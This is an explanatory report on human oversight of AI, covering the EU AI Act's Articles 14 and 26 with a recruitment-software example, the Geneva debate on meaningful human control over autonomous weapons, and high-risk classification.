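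The duties on using and monitoring the system depend on the provider's instructions, so they require little when the instructions lack detail. The parcel company might receive a two-page leaflet whose only line on oversight is "A qualified person should review all results." The company could easily follow this, but doing so would achieve very little. The provider would probably have breached Article 14, which required it to identify suitable measures and enable the overseer to understand the system's limits.

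The parcel company has a problem too, because it must appoint competent and trained people regardless of the instructions. A recruiter can hardly be competent to oversee a ranking if nobody has told her where it tends to fail. The company would have to press the provider for more information, test the software itself or stop using it. Article 26 does not state this explicitly, and it does not require a deployer to write the missing instructions. A company that followed poor instructions exactly would have a respectable defence, though probably not a complete one. Gaps in the instructions would not remove its duties under other laws, such as the GDPR.

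### When an overseer is effective

The Act requires effective oversight without defining "effective". Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, treat reducing risk as the aim and ask when we can rely on a person to achieve it. They propose four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet. The table applies these conditions to the recruiter and lists the abilities in paragraph 4 that the team matches to them.

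| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the recruiter could lack it | Match in paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | An applicant she moves up drops back when the list refreshes | (d), (e) |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the possible responses | She sees ranks but no CVs | (a), (c), partly (b) |
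| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | After four hours of similar CVs her mind wanders | (b), (d), (e) |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, while giving other interests their due | Her bonus depends on filling the jobs quickly | No direct match; (b) comes closest |

Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which adds to their knowledge and causal power. The Act barely addresses their intentions, because it regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues suggest that its heavy fines give companies a reason to behave properly, but a fine on a parcel company does not penalise a recruiter there whose bonus rewards speed.

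Recruitment is their example of conflicting roles. An HR manager who oversees the system has to both pick the best candidates and prevent unfairness. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason to leave the ranking alone. An employer could avoid this by giving oversight to someone who is not responsible for hiring results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on co-design workshops and research into job design, proposes the more modest remedy of making the overseer's job motivating and satisfying. Designers may not be able to stop an ill-intentioned overseer, but such a job makes good intentions more likely.

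On this account, a person who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for how well she reduces the risk. Oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible in this sense and also has fitting intentions. An employer therefore cannot make an overseer morally responsible merely by appointing her to take the blame. If the recruiter never saw the CVs, she was not morally responsible for the bad ranking, whatever her job title. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

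The word "sufficient" is the weak point of Sterz and colleagues' definition. The overseer must have sufficient knowledge, which means enough to achieve the aim of oversight. Whenever a recruiter misses a discriminatory ranking, one can conclude afterwards that she did not know enough. This makes the definition hard to refute, but it does little to help the parcel company decide beforehand how much training to buy. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness on the grounds that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things, and they leave open how effective oversight must be.

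The definition also centres on one person, though in many companies a junior recruiter reads the CVs while the HR director has the authority to overrule the software. Neither can oversee it effectively alone, but together they may be able to if the recruiter's warnings reach the director before the rejections go out.

The four conditions are more useful than paragraph 4 for finding faults, because they expose controls that do nothing and overseers with a conflict of interest. They do not replace a test of whether the recruiter notices errors, which current methods for checking compliance tend to omit. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into checks and divides them into "controls", which examine processes and documents, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. Its seven checks for human oversight, which include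 a working manual override and tamper-evident logs, are all controls, so passing them does not show whether the recruiter would spot a bad ranking.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), longer checklists may still fall short of the Act's goal of reducing risk, and there is no natural limit to what they could include, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of her shift.

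### Autonomy counts, and capability counts only indirectly

Under paragraph 3, oversight must be stricter for more autonomous systems. Software that only suggests an order for reading CVs needs less oversight than software that sends out rejections. A provider may do less for a system that does little on its own, but paragraph 1 still requires effective oversight of every high-risk system.

Article 14's sliding scale of oversight applies only to high-risk systems. The parcel company may also run an agent that negotiates with packaging suppliers all day without supervision. The agent has far more autonomy than the ranking software, but Article 14 does not apply to it unless its purpose is one the Act treats as high-risk.

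Capability is missing from paragraph 3, though it can still enter through risk. Imagine that the provider replaces its ranking model and the number of badly misplaced applicants falls from 50 in 600 to 20. The probability of harm is lower, so the provider can argue for lighter oversight. But the new model may also write a fluent justification for every rank. If the recruiter used to catch half of the errors and now catches one in ten, 25 errors got through before and 18 get through now. The improvement is real but much smaller than the model's accuracy suggests, and most of the recruiter's contribution has disappeared. (The figures are invented, and how often reviewers catch errors is an empirical matter.)

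In that case oversight needs to be redesigned more than reduced, for example by having the recruiter judge a CV before she sees the model's reasons. Paragraph 3 supports either conclusion. The provider makes the first assessment, and it has a commercial interest in lighter oversight. Paragraph 2 also limits which risks matter. If the new model could also write malicious software, that would be relevant only if someone might foreseeably misuse a recruitment tool that way.

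Capability also affects the duty through ability (a), which covers understanding the system's "relevant capacities and limitations". When the model changes, the provider has to explain what the new one can do and where it fails. This makes the duty stricter only in what the recruiter has to understand. It may lead to a longer manual and another day of training without giving her any new power over the system.

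A model could eventually become so capable that no recruiter can properly understand its limits. If nobody can effectively oversee it, the provider should not sell it for a high-risk use, because paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires effective oversight without qualification. The provider would point out that paragraph 4 requires only "appropriate and proportionate" understanding, but the better reading is that this qualifier applies only to the five abilities listed there. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about one type of system, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Whether human overseers can keep up with agents more generally depends on more than the wording of Article 14.

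### Standards and guidance, mostly in draft

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The human oversight standard is now prEN 18229-3. Older documents cite prEN 18229-1, which originally combined logging, transparency and human oversight, but the current Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May, covers only logging. The German standards institute DIN published prEN 18229-3 for comment on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October.

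Making a harmonised standard takes six steps, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and public enquiry is the third. A formal vote, publication and the Commission's assessment normally follow. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC have agreed to publish six of their most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026. That schedule would be fast for a draft that was still open for comment in October.

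The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for human approval of every output, although the part on biometric identification has a heading on preventing unreviewed results. Other headings cover the time available to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, testing for automation bias, and limits on residual risk when the provider leaves measures to the deployer. If the final text sets a firm limit on that residual risk, providers will find it harder to give deployers a procedure in place of a control they should have built.

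The draft helps the supplier more than the parcel company, because it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope published in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same document. Even for the supplier, a standard would not settle every dispute, because courts will still have to decide whether particular measures were effective under Article 14, as Sterz and colleagues point out.

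The European Commission has been slower to issue guidance on oversight than on classification. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), it announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, which would cover Articles 14 and 26. Like the classification guidelines, these would not bind the Court of Justice.

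The most detailed official advice so far comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA (2025) developed its non-binding guideline in a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme for companies. The guideline explains Article 14 using two invented examples, a system that awards social aid and a smart insulin pump.

Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that produces deliberate mistakes, such as an aid payment that does not fit the family's income, and the deployer watches whether its staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted mistake in live use could become a real one. This tests the overseer directly, which the seven controls did not, though staff who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual.

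AESIA is also stricter than the Act about when human review should happen. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act and correcting it afterwards, because harm to someone's rights can be difficult to undo. Article 14 contains no general requirement of this kind, and the three categories in the draft European standard appear to leave more room for later correction. AESIA plans to update its guideline as the standards develop, so its advice to Spanish companies may change.

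### The oversight file for the applicant-ranking system

The parcel company would need to show an inspector how its oversight works. The Act does not prescribe a single "oversight file", but the supplier's technical documentation and the company's own records can serve as one. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart does not show that the recruiter understood the software or had the authority to overrule it.

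The supplier's part of the file covers the system's intended purpose, its known weaknesses, its controls and the instructions. The company adds the recruiter's name, her training record, her written authority to depart from the ranking and the hours set aside for oversight. The file should also hold the results of forced-error tests and a log of each proposed rank and what the recruiter did with it. AESIA recommends recording both.

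If the recruiter opens only the top 60 CVs, the software has in effect rejected the other 540 applicants, even though it officially rejects nobody. The file should therefore show that someone also reads a sample from below the cut-off. Without that sample, the recruiter can correct rankings that are too high but not mistaken rejections, which are more likely to harm someone's rights.

Now the supplier releases a version that also invites applicants to interview, answers their questions by chat and sends the rejections itself. The system is still high-risk, but paragraph 3 requires stricter measures because it is more autonomous.

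| Part of the file | The software ranks | The software also contacts and rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ordering CVs for a recruiter who decides | A list of the messages it may send, and which ones need approval |
| Overseer | A recruiter with time to review the list | The same, plus someone on duty whenever it can send messages |
| Information | CV, rank and known weaknesses | The same, plus chats, sent messages and the reason for each rejection |
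| Means of intervention | Reorder, ignore or suspend the ranking | Hold a rejection before it goes out, withdraw it, or stop a batch halfway |
| Tests | Planted errors in the ranking | Planted errors in messages and chat answers as well |

The means of intervention need the most thought. When the software only ranked applicants, the recruiter could disregard a result by taking no action. Once a rejection has reached an applicant, the recruiter has to reverse it, and by then the applicant may have taken another job. The supplier could build in a delay of two working days before any rejection goes out. It also has to define the safe state that the stop button puts the software in. If the recruiter halts the software after 200 of 540 rejections, applicants with interview appointments should keep them, and someone needs a list of what each applicant has been told.

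Following AESIA's advice, the recruiter would review every rejection before approving it. At three minutes each, 540 rejections take 27 hours. Reviewing one in ten during the two-day delay takes less than three hours. But if 20 of the 540 rejections are mistaken, a random one-in-ten sample will contain about two of them, and the other 18 will go out unless those two reveal a pattern. The commensurate clause does not specify which arrangement is enough. For a job that people depend on, with only 540 rejections to check, reviewing every rejection seems the safer choice for the company. It would be harder to justify with 50,000 rejections.

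Full approval also helps the company comply with the GDPR. Nannini and colleagues treat a recruitment agent of this kind as both a high-risk system and a trigger for Article 22. The company needs one of that article's exceptions if the software rejects people by itself, but not if the recruiter genuinely considers each rejection beforehand. Reviewing only a sample does not meet that condition for applicants outside the sample, and it would probably not satisfy a data protection authority.

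The answer also depends on who made the change. If the parcel company itself connected the old ranking software to its email system, the supplier's instructions would not cover what the software now does, and the company would probably be breaching its duty to follow them. A large enough modification could also make the company the provider in law, responsible for all of Article 14.

A better ranking model with the same permissions requires less. The supplier has to describe the new model's limits, and AESIA advises special attention to training with each new version. The company would be wise to repeat the forced-error tests, though *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that it is unclear how often anyone must reassess oversight. The commensurate clause does not oblige the recruiter to read more CVs because the model has become more capable,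 and if the model's error rate falls, the company may argue that she can read fewer.

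## Meaningful human control over weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14's human oversight requirement does not cover military weapons. The closest counterpart for weapons is meaningful human control, a standard for the role humans must play in the use of force. No treaty in force contains it. Campaigners, governments and philosophers have debated it since 2013, and in November 2026 the states that discuss these weapons in Geneva extended their work on rules by two years.

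International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Those duties bind people and states, not machines. It remains unclear how much a person has to know and decide about an attack for it to count as that person's own when sensors and software picked the target.

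### From a campaign paper to the Geneva talks

The British NGO Article 36, named after the treaty provision that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The UK government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 asked how much control that meant and called on ministers to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

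Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 paper for Article 36. They thought almost everyone would reject a machine that applies force with no human control. They thought people should also reject an arrangement in which someone presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation. She is present and formally in charge, so meaningful control must require more than that. In their view, she needs a predictable and reliable weapon, accurate information about it and the place of the attack, time to intervene, and a system that holds her to account.

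The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017. The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

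The experts' working draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful" human control. The NGO Article 36 seems not to have minded much. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told the group in 2025 that either phrase was an "overarching shorthand", which more specific rules on the weapon and its context would have to fill in. That seems right, since the word "meaningful" gives little guidance to an officer about to launch a drone. Others did mind the change, and the programme of the September 2026 session, published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

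### The American alternative: appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States had its own formula before Article 36 published its paper. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Judgment" is looser than "control" because a commander can exercise it entirely before the launch. A commander who studies an area for a day and then launches a munition that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but given up control. "Appropriate" is also flexible. American officials explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

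The directive still requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without outside approval.

It last did so on 25 January 2023, keeping the central phrase. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) still cites that version, which suggests it had not been replaced when Sari wrote.

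The December 2025 draft seems to combine the two traditions. It takes "control" from the campaigners and "judgement" from the United States, and its term "context-appropriate" serves much the same purpose as "appropriate levels".

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends this theory from individuals to systems of people, machines and procedures, and proposes two conditions for meaningful human control.

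One condition for meaningful human control is called tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by changing the facts and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. If a commander targets a radar truck and a school class then stops beside it, she has a strong reason not to strike. The system tracks that reason if the strike would then not happen, whether because the weapon detects the children, an operator calls off the attack, or the commander had already excluded roads near schools.

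Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, similarly treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. It holds that accountability is impossible without that control.

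Under this account, meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to press a button. An unattended machine can meet both conditions in the right setting, and a weapon can fail them even with an operator's hand on the trigger if she is exhausted. The account treats control as a property of the whole arrangement, whereas Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an individual overseer of a high-risk system.

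One difficulty with meaningful human control is deciding whose reasons count. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on 'killer robots' would not stop 'human safaris'…* (2026) describes how a Russian drone chased a 52-year-old vegetable seller through a market in Kherson on 4 August. He held up a handful of garlic to show the camera what he was. The operator detonated the drone anyway, and the man survived with shrapnel wounds. No part of the attack was autonomous. The drone did what its operator wanted, and investigators could in principle trace the attack to him.

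Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that only relevant *moral* reasons count, and that a wish to kill a trader is not one. But then meaningful human control would include much of the law of war by definition, and no criminal attack could count as being under full human control. A less demanding definition seems better. Human control makes it possible to stop an attack and to hold someone responsible for it, but it does not ensure that people use their control well.

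### The Red Cross and limits on targets, area and time

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also called for human supervisors who could intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

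These limits make tracking achievable, because a commander can find out what is in four square kilometres this hour but cannot foresee everything that will match a sensor's target profile across 500 square kilometres in a week.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the type of target matters. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and they stay that way. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops but loses that status when it returns to civilian use, so a weapon assigned the bus as a target in the morning may hit commuters in the afternoon.

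A person's status can change even faster, if they surrender or are wounded. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It also fears that such weapons would spread to policing, where human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort.

Russia disagrees about where the risk lies. Its delegate argued at a preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm of war, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That may be true of some of them, but it is a weaker argument against limits on what they may target and where they may operate, since a more accurate weapon would keep most of its advantage within those limits.

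### A ship's automatic defence gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without anyone approving the shot. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second and detected six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, which leaves the crew little time to deliberate.

According to E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021), defensive systems like the ship's anti-missile gun are relatively uncontroversial because they operate within strict parameters that they cannot change, and because attacking ordnance raises few legal or ethical problems. A missile cannot surrender, so the gun needs to respond to very few reasons for or against firing. The captain who orders automatic mode knows what it does and is responsible for it. The gun also fits most of the ICRC's limits, since its targets are military by nature, it covers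 only a few kilometres around the ship, and the crew can turn it off. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review, as long as they target materiel and not people.

Meaningful human control over a Phalanx in automatic mode depends largely on the captain's knowledge of what is in the sky. A captain who uses that mode under missile attack in the open ocean has meaningful control, but may well not have it beside a busy airport. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. The crew ejected safely.

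### A loitering munition with one area and one hour

An officer launches a munition that will circle over a square two kilometres on each side for one hour and strike any tank it recognises. She has studied recent footage of the area and seen no houses. She does not know which tank it will hit, or when.

*Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a United States statement at the Geneva talks, classes a missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires. The same missile counts as autonomous if it loiters over an area and finds a tank itself.

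The Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, made a similar distinction in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He separated a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as one particular formation, from a category within which the system finds its own targets. "Any tank in the square" is a category, so the officer is using an autonomous weapon.

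She probably has meaningful human control over the weapon, because tanks are military by nature, the area is small, and she understands the weapon. But within the hour, a column of refugees moving at 30 kilometres an hour could reach the tanks from well outside her footage. Her claim to meaningful control is much stronger if she can watch the area and abort.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that flew into a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants, probably the first deaths caused by autonomous drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He was describing the kind of product he makes, and the dead may all have been lawful targets. But the only limit in this description is the area, so nothing in it would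 have spared a soldier in that field who raised his hands.

The attack fails the tracking condition because the drones could not respond to the reason not to kill a surrendering soldier. The ICRC's proposed ban would also cover it. Whether the American wording permits it is less clear, since a commander might say she exercised her judgment by choosing a field with only enemy troops in it. She would still have to comply with the ordinary rule against attacking people who surrender.

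### A target list that a person approves in seconds

Some military software only recommends targets. A person approves each one, and a pilot or gun crew carries out the strike. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that such decision-support systems may lead to many more civilian deaths even if they don't qualify as autonomous weapons.

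The best-known case, an Israeli military system called Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published accounts of it by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By these accounts, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, a number that commentators still repeat, for example in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the accounts, officers mostly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it marked.

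The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so the public record does not show who is right.

The difference in workload is large. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours of review. At ten minutes each they take more than 6,100. (Nobody claims that every name received the same treatment.)

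If the officers' account is right, meaningful human control was missing even though a human approved every target. Tracking fails because evidence that a man was on the list by mistake was very unlikely to change the outcome. Tracing probably leads to whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough, rather than to the officer at the screen, who did not know why the software had marked the man. If the military's account is right, analysts were using a search tool and making their own decisions.

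The Amsterdam judges faced much the same uncertainty in the Uber case and resolved it by making the company prove what its reviewers had done. European data protection authorities also treat a decision as solely automated if the reviewer has no real influence on it. The weapons talks have no such rule. The December 2025 draft covered systems that engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" but did not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening. A token approval may therefore be enough to keep a system out of the talks.

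RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a news report on the November talks, says that American and Russian delegates had earlier removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The closest wording in the December draft was weaker, calling for a human to assess legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

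### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026. The report is not binding. It contains "elements of an instrument", which states could later turn into a treaty or a political declaration, or not use at all.

The chair summarised the key element as a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. The word order was deliberate. On the last day of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. The agreed phrase attaches it only to "judgment", so a literal-minded reader could argue that an automatic safety mechanism supplies the control. In its summary, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch interprets the report more generously, as affirming that both human control and human judgment are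 required.

States struggled to agree on these paragraphs. The day before the talks were due to end, the chair grouped the ones on the human role into a single package and moved them to an informal evening session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States wanted flexibility in how people exercise human judgment.

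The December 2025 draft gives an idea of the practical measures behind the phrase:

- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or neutralises itself
- a responsible chain of command

Human Rights Watch regards the final report as significantly weaker than earlier drafts, and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. These states had references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. The text also now refers only to humanitarian law rather than to international law in general. An earlier paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful systems had already been removed, which Austria said it regretted.

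Some of the substance may remain without the words. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. The text requires only that understanding be possible because, as he had explained a day before the deadline, actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly obliges providers to enable understanding and leaves the rest to the deployer.

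Türkiye accepted the text but put on record its interpretation that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Few serious proposals demand constant control, so that second point is hard to dispute. If other states also hold that the phrase creates no new legal standard, the September agreement will have changed very little.

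### The Review Conference and its two-year mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. It gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, as A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reported. The conference did not decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, and the experts are to include that question when they recommend its legal form in 2028.

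According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Its president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

Most states wanted to go further and negotiate a treaty. In September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 voting parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters during the November conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations. Campaigners see the General Assembly as the alternative forum because it doesn't require consensus.

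The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel as an opponent too. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. According to a Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine, diplomats said the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks while the American delegation sought a consensus statement. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement, and China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year.

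The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. According to A News, it still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. On 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems. The September elements had left out both that ban and the restriction to targets that are military by nature, which the ICRC, in its August working paper, had asked the group to add.

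### Does control tighten as weapons become more capable?

The scope of the September text does depend on a capability, though a narrow one. The chair recorded that the characterisation is based on the words "is capable of", not on a system's designed purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and did not adopt them. An armed drone sold for remote piloting would therefore fall within the definition if it can also find and attack targets on its own. If an update gave thousands of existing drones that ability, the text would cover them without amendment.

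Improving a system's other abilities does not affect whether it is covered by a requirement for human control. A target-recommendation system can become ten times better at analysing intercepted calls and still not be covered, while a decades-old defence gun is covered because it fires by itself.

How much control the standard requires depends mostly on how predictable the weapon is. For example, a hypothetical tank-seeking munition might mistake five vehicles in a hundred for tanks, all of them tractors with raised buckets. An officer could use it quite safely by keeping it away from farmland. A second munition might make only one mistake in a hundred, but with no pattern that anyone can find. Because the officer can't predict where that mistake will occur, she would have to reduce the area, the operating time or the number of strikes, or watch each strike.

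A more capable weapon needs tighter control if its behaviour is harder to anticipate, and less control if greater skill makes it more predictable. The December draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The loss of "predictability" and "explainability" from the September text weakens this standard, because those words would have obliged states to test whether a weapon's behaviour can be anticipated. The American directive keeps a version of that check by requiring a system to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

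The evidence on whether the operator can still prevent harm is less encouraging. Experts cited by RBC-Ukraine say that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. If ten drones each present a target in the same minute, the operator has six seconds per target and must still meet the same legal standard.

A general-purpose model also makes tracing difficult. A language model is not a weapon, even when it summarises intelligence reports. It falls within the December draft's definition only as part of a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage targets on its own. The armed forces could quickly create that combination by connecting the model to a drone's controls. The model's developer may know how often it misreads images but nothing about the mission, and the commander who knows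 the mission has little idea how the model fails. However capable the model is, the tracing condition is met only if someone knows enough about both.

This is one reason a supplier might want its own limits. Savage Minds describes a falling-out between the AI company Anthropic and the US defence department over the limits of autonomous systems in war. A supplier's restrictions could keep its model out of weapons that nobody can adequately control, and they could take effect years before any protocol. But they would not work as a general standard, because they would bind only that company's customers, and a military that disliked them could buy a different model.

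## What brings a system under the duty: intended purpose for systems, computing power for models

The September text on autonomous weapons covers a system because of what it can do, whereas the AI Act's oversight duty depends on the purpose for which the provider offers a system. The European Parliament's research service says the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

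### Regulated products and listed uses

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because of its link to a regulated product or because of its use. The product rule covers goods already subject to EU safety legislation, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI is high-risk under this rule if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. In a lift, software that detects a door fault and stops the car is a safety component, but software that predicts the busiest floor to shorten waits normally is not.

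The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, define safety components broadly. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), these components include AI that was not designed for safety but whose failure could endanger people, such as lane assistance in cars. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but this does not take its AI out of the high-risk class. The draft appeared before the Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so the final guidelines may define the term less broadly.

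Recruitment software is high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed under these areas, and that list is exhaustive.

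Small differences in purpose can therefore decide whether a system is high-risk. The bank's scoring of the woman who wanted a car loan is high-risk. Under the draft, the same bank's scoring of a limited company for a much larger loan is not, even if the software checks the finances of the owner who backs the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo is not on the list. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, it is on the list, though its face-matching may be no better. The buyer's identity can also matter. According to Mondaq, software that protects a water supply is high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity.

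The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight areas already listed, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already there. Under Article 7, it must consider factors such as how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. Autonomy can thus bring a new kind of system under the oversight duty, though slowly. The Commission must review the list every year. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the first review, in May 2026, found no immediate need to change Annex III.

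### Military systems and research before release

The Act excludes military, defence and national security systems only while they are used exclusively for those purposes. If a company develops face-recognition software for an army and later sells it to a city police force, the Act covers the police version.

The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before release. A developer can work on a hiring tool for two years without meeting any high-risk requirement, provided it does not put the tool on the market or into service. This exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Act would apply to a trial on 600 real applicants. A developer that uses the tool for its own recruitment also puts it into service, even if it never sells a copy.

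### Four exceptions for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions and meets at least one of four conditions.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
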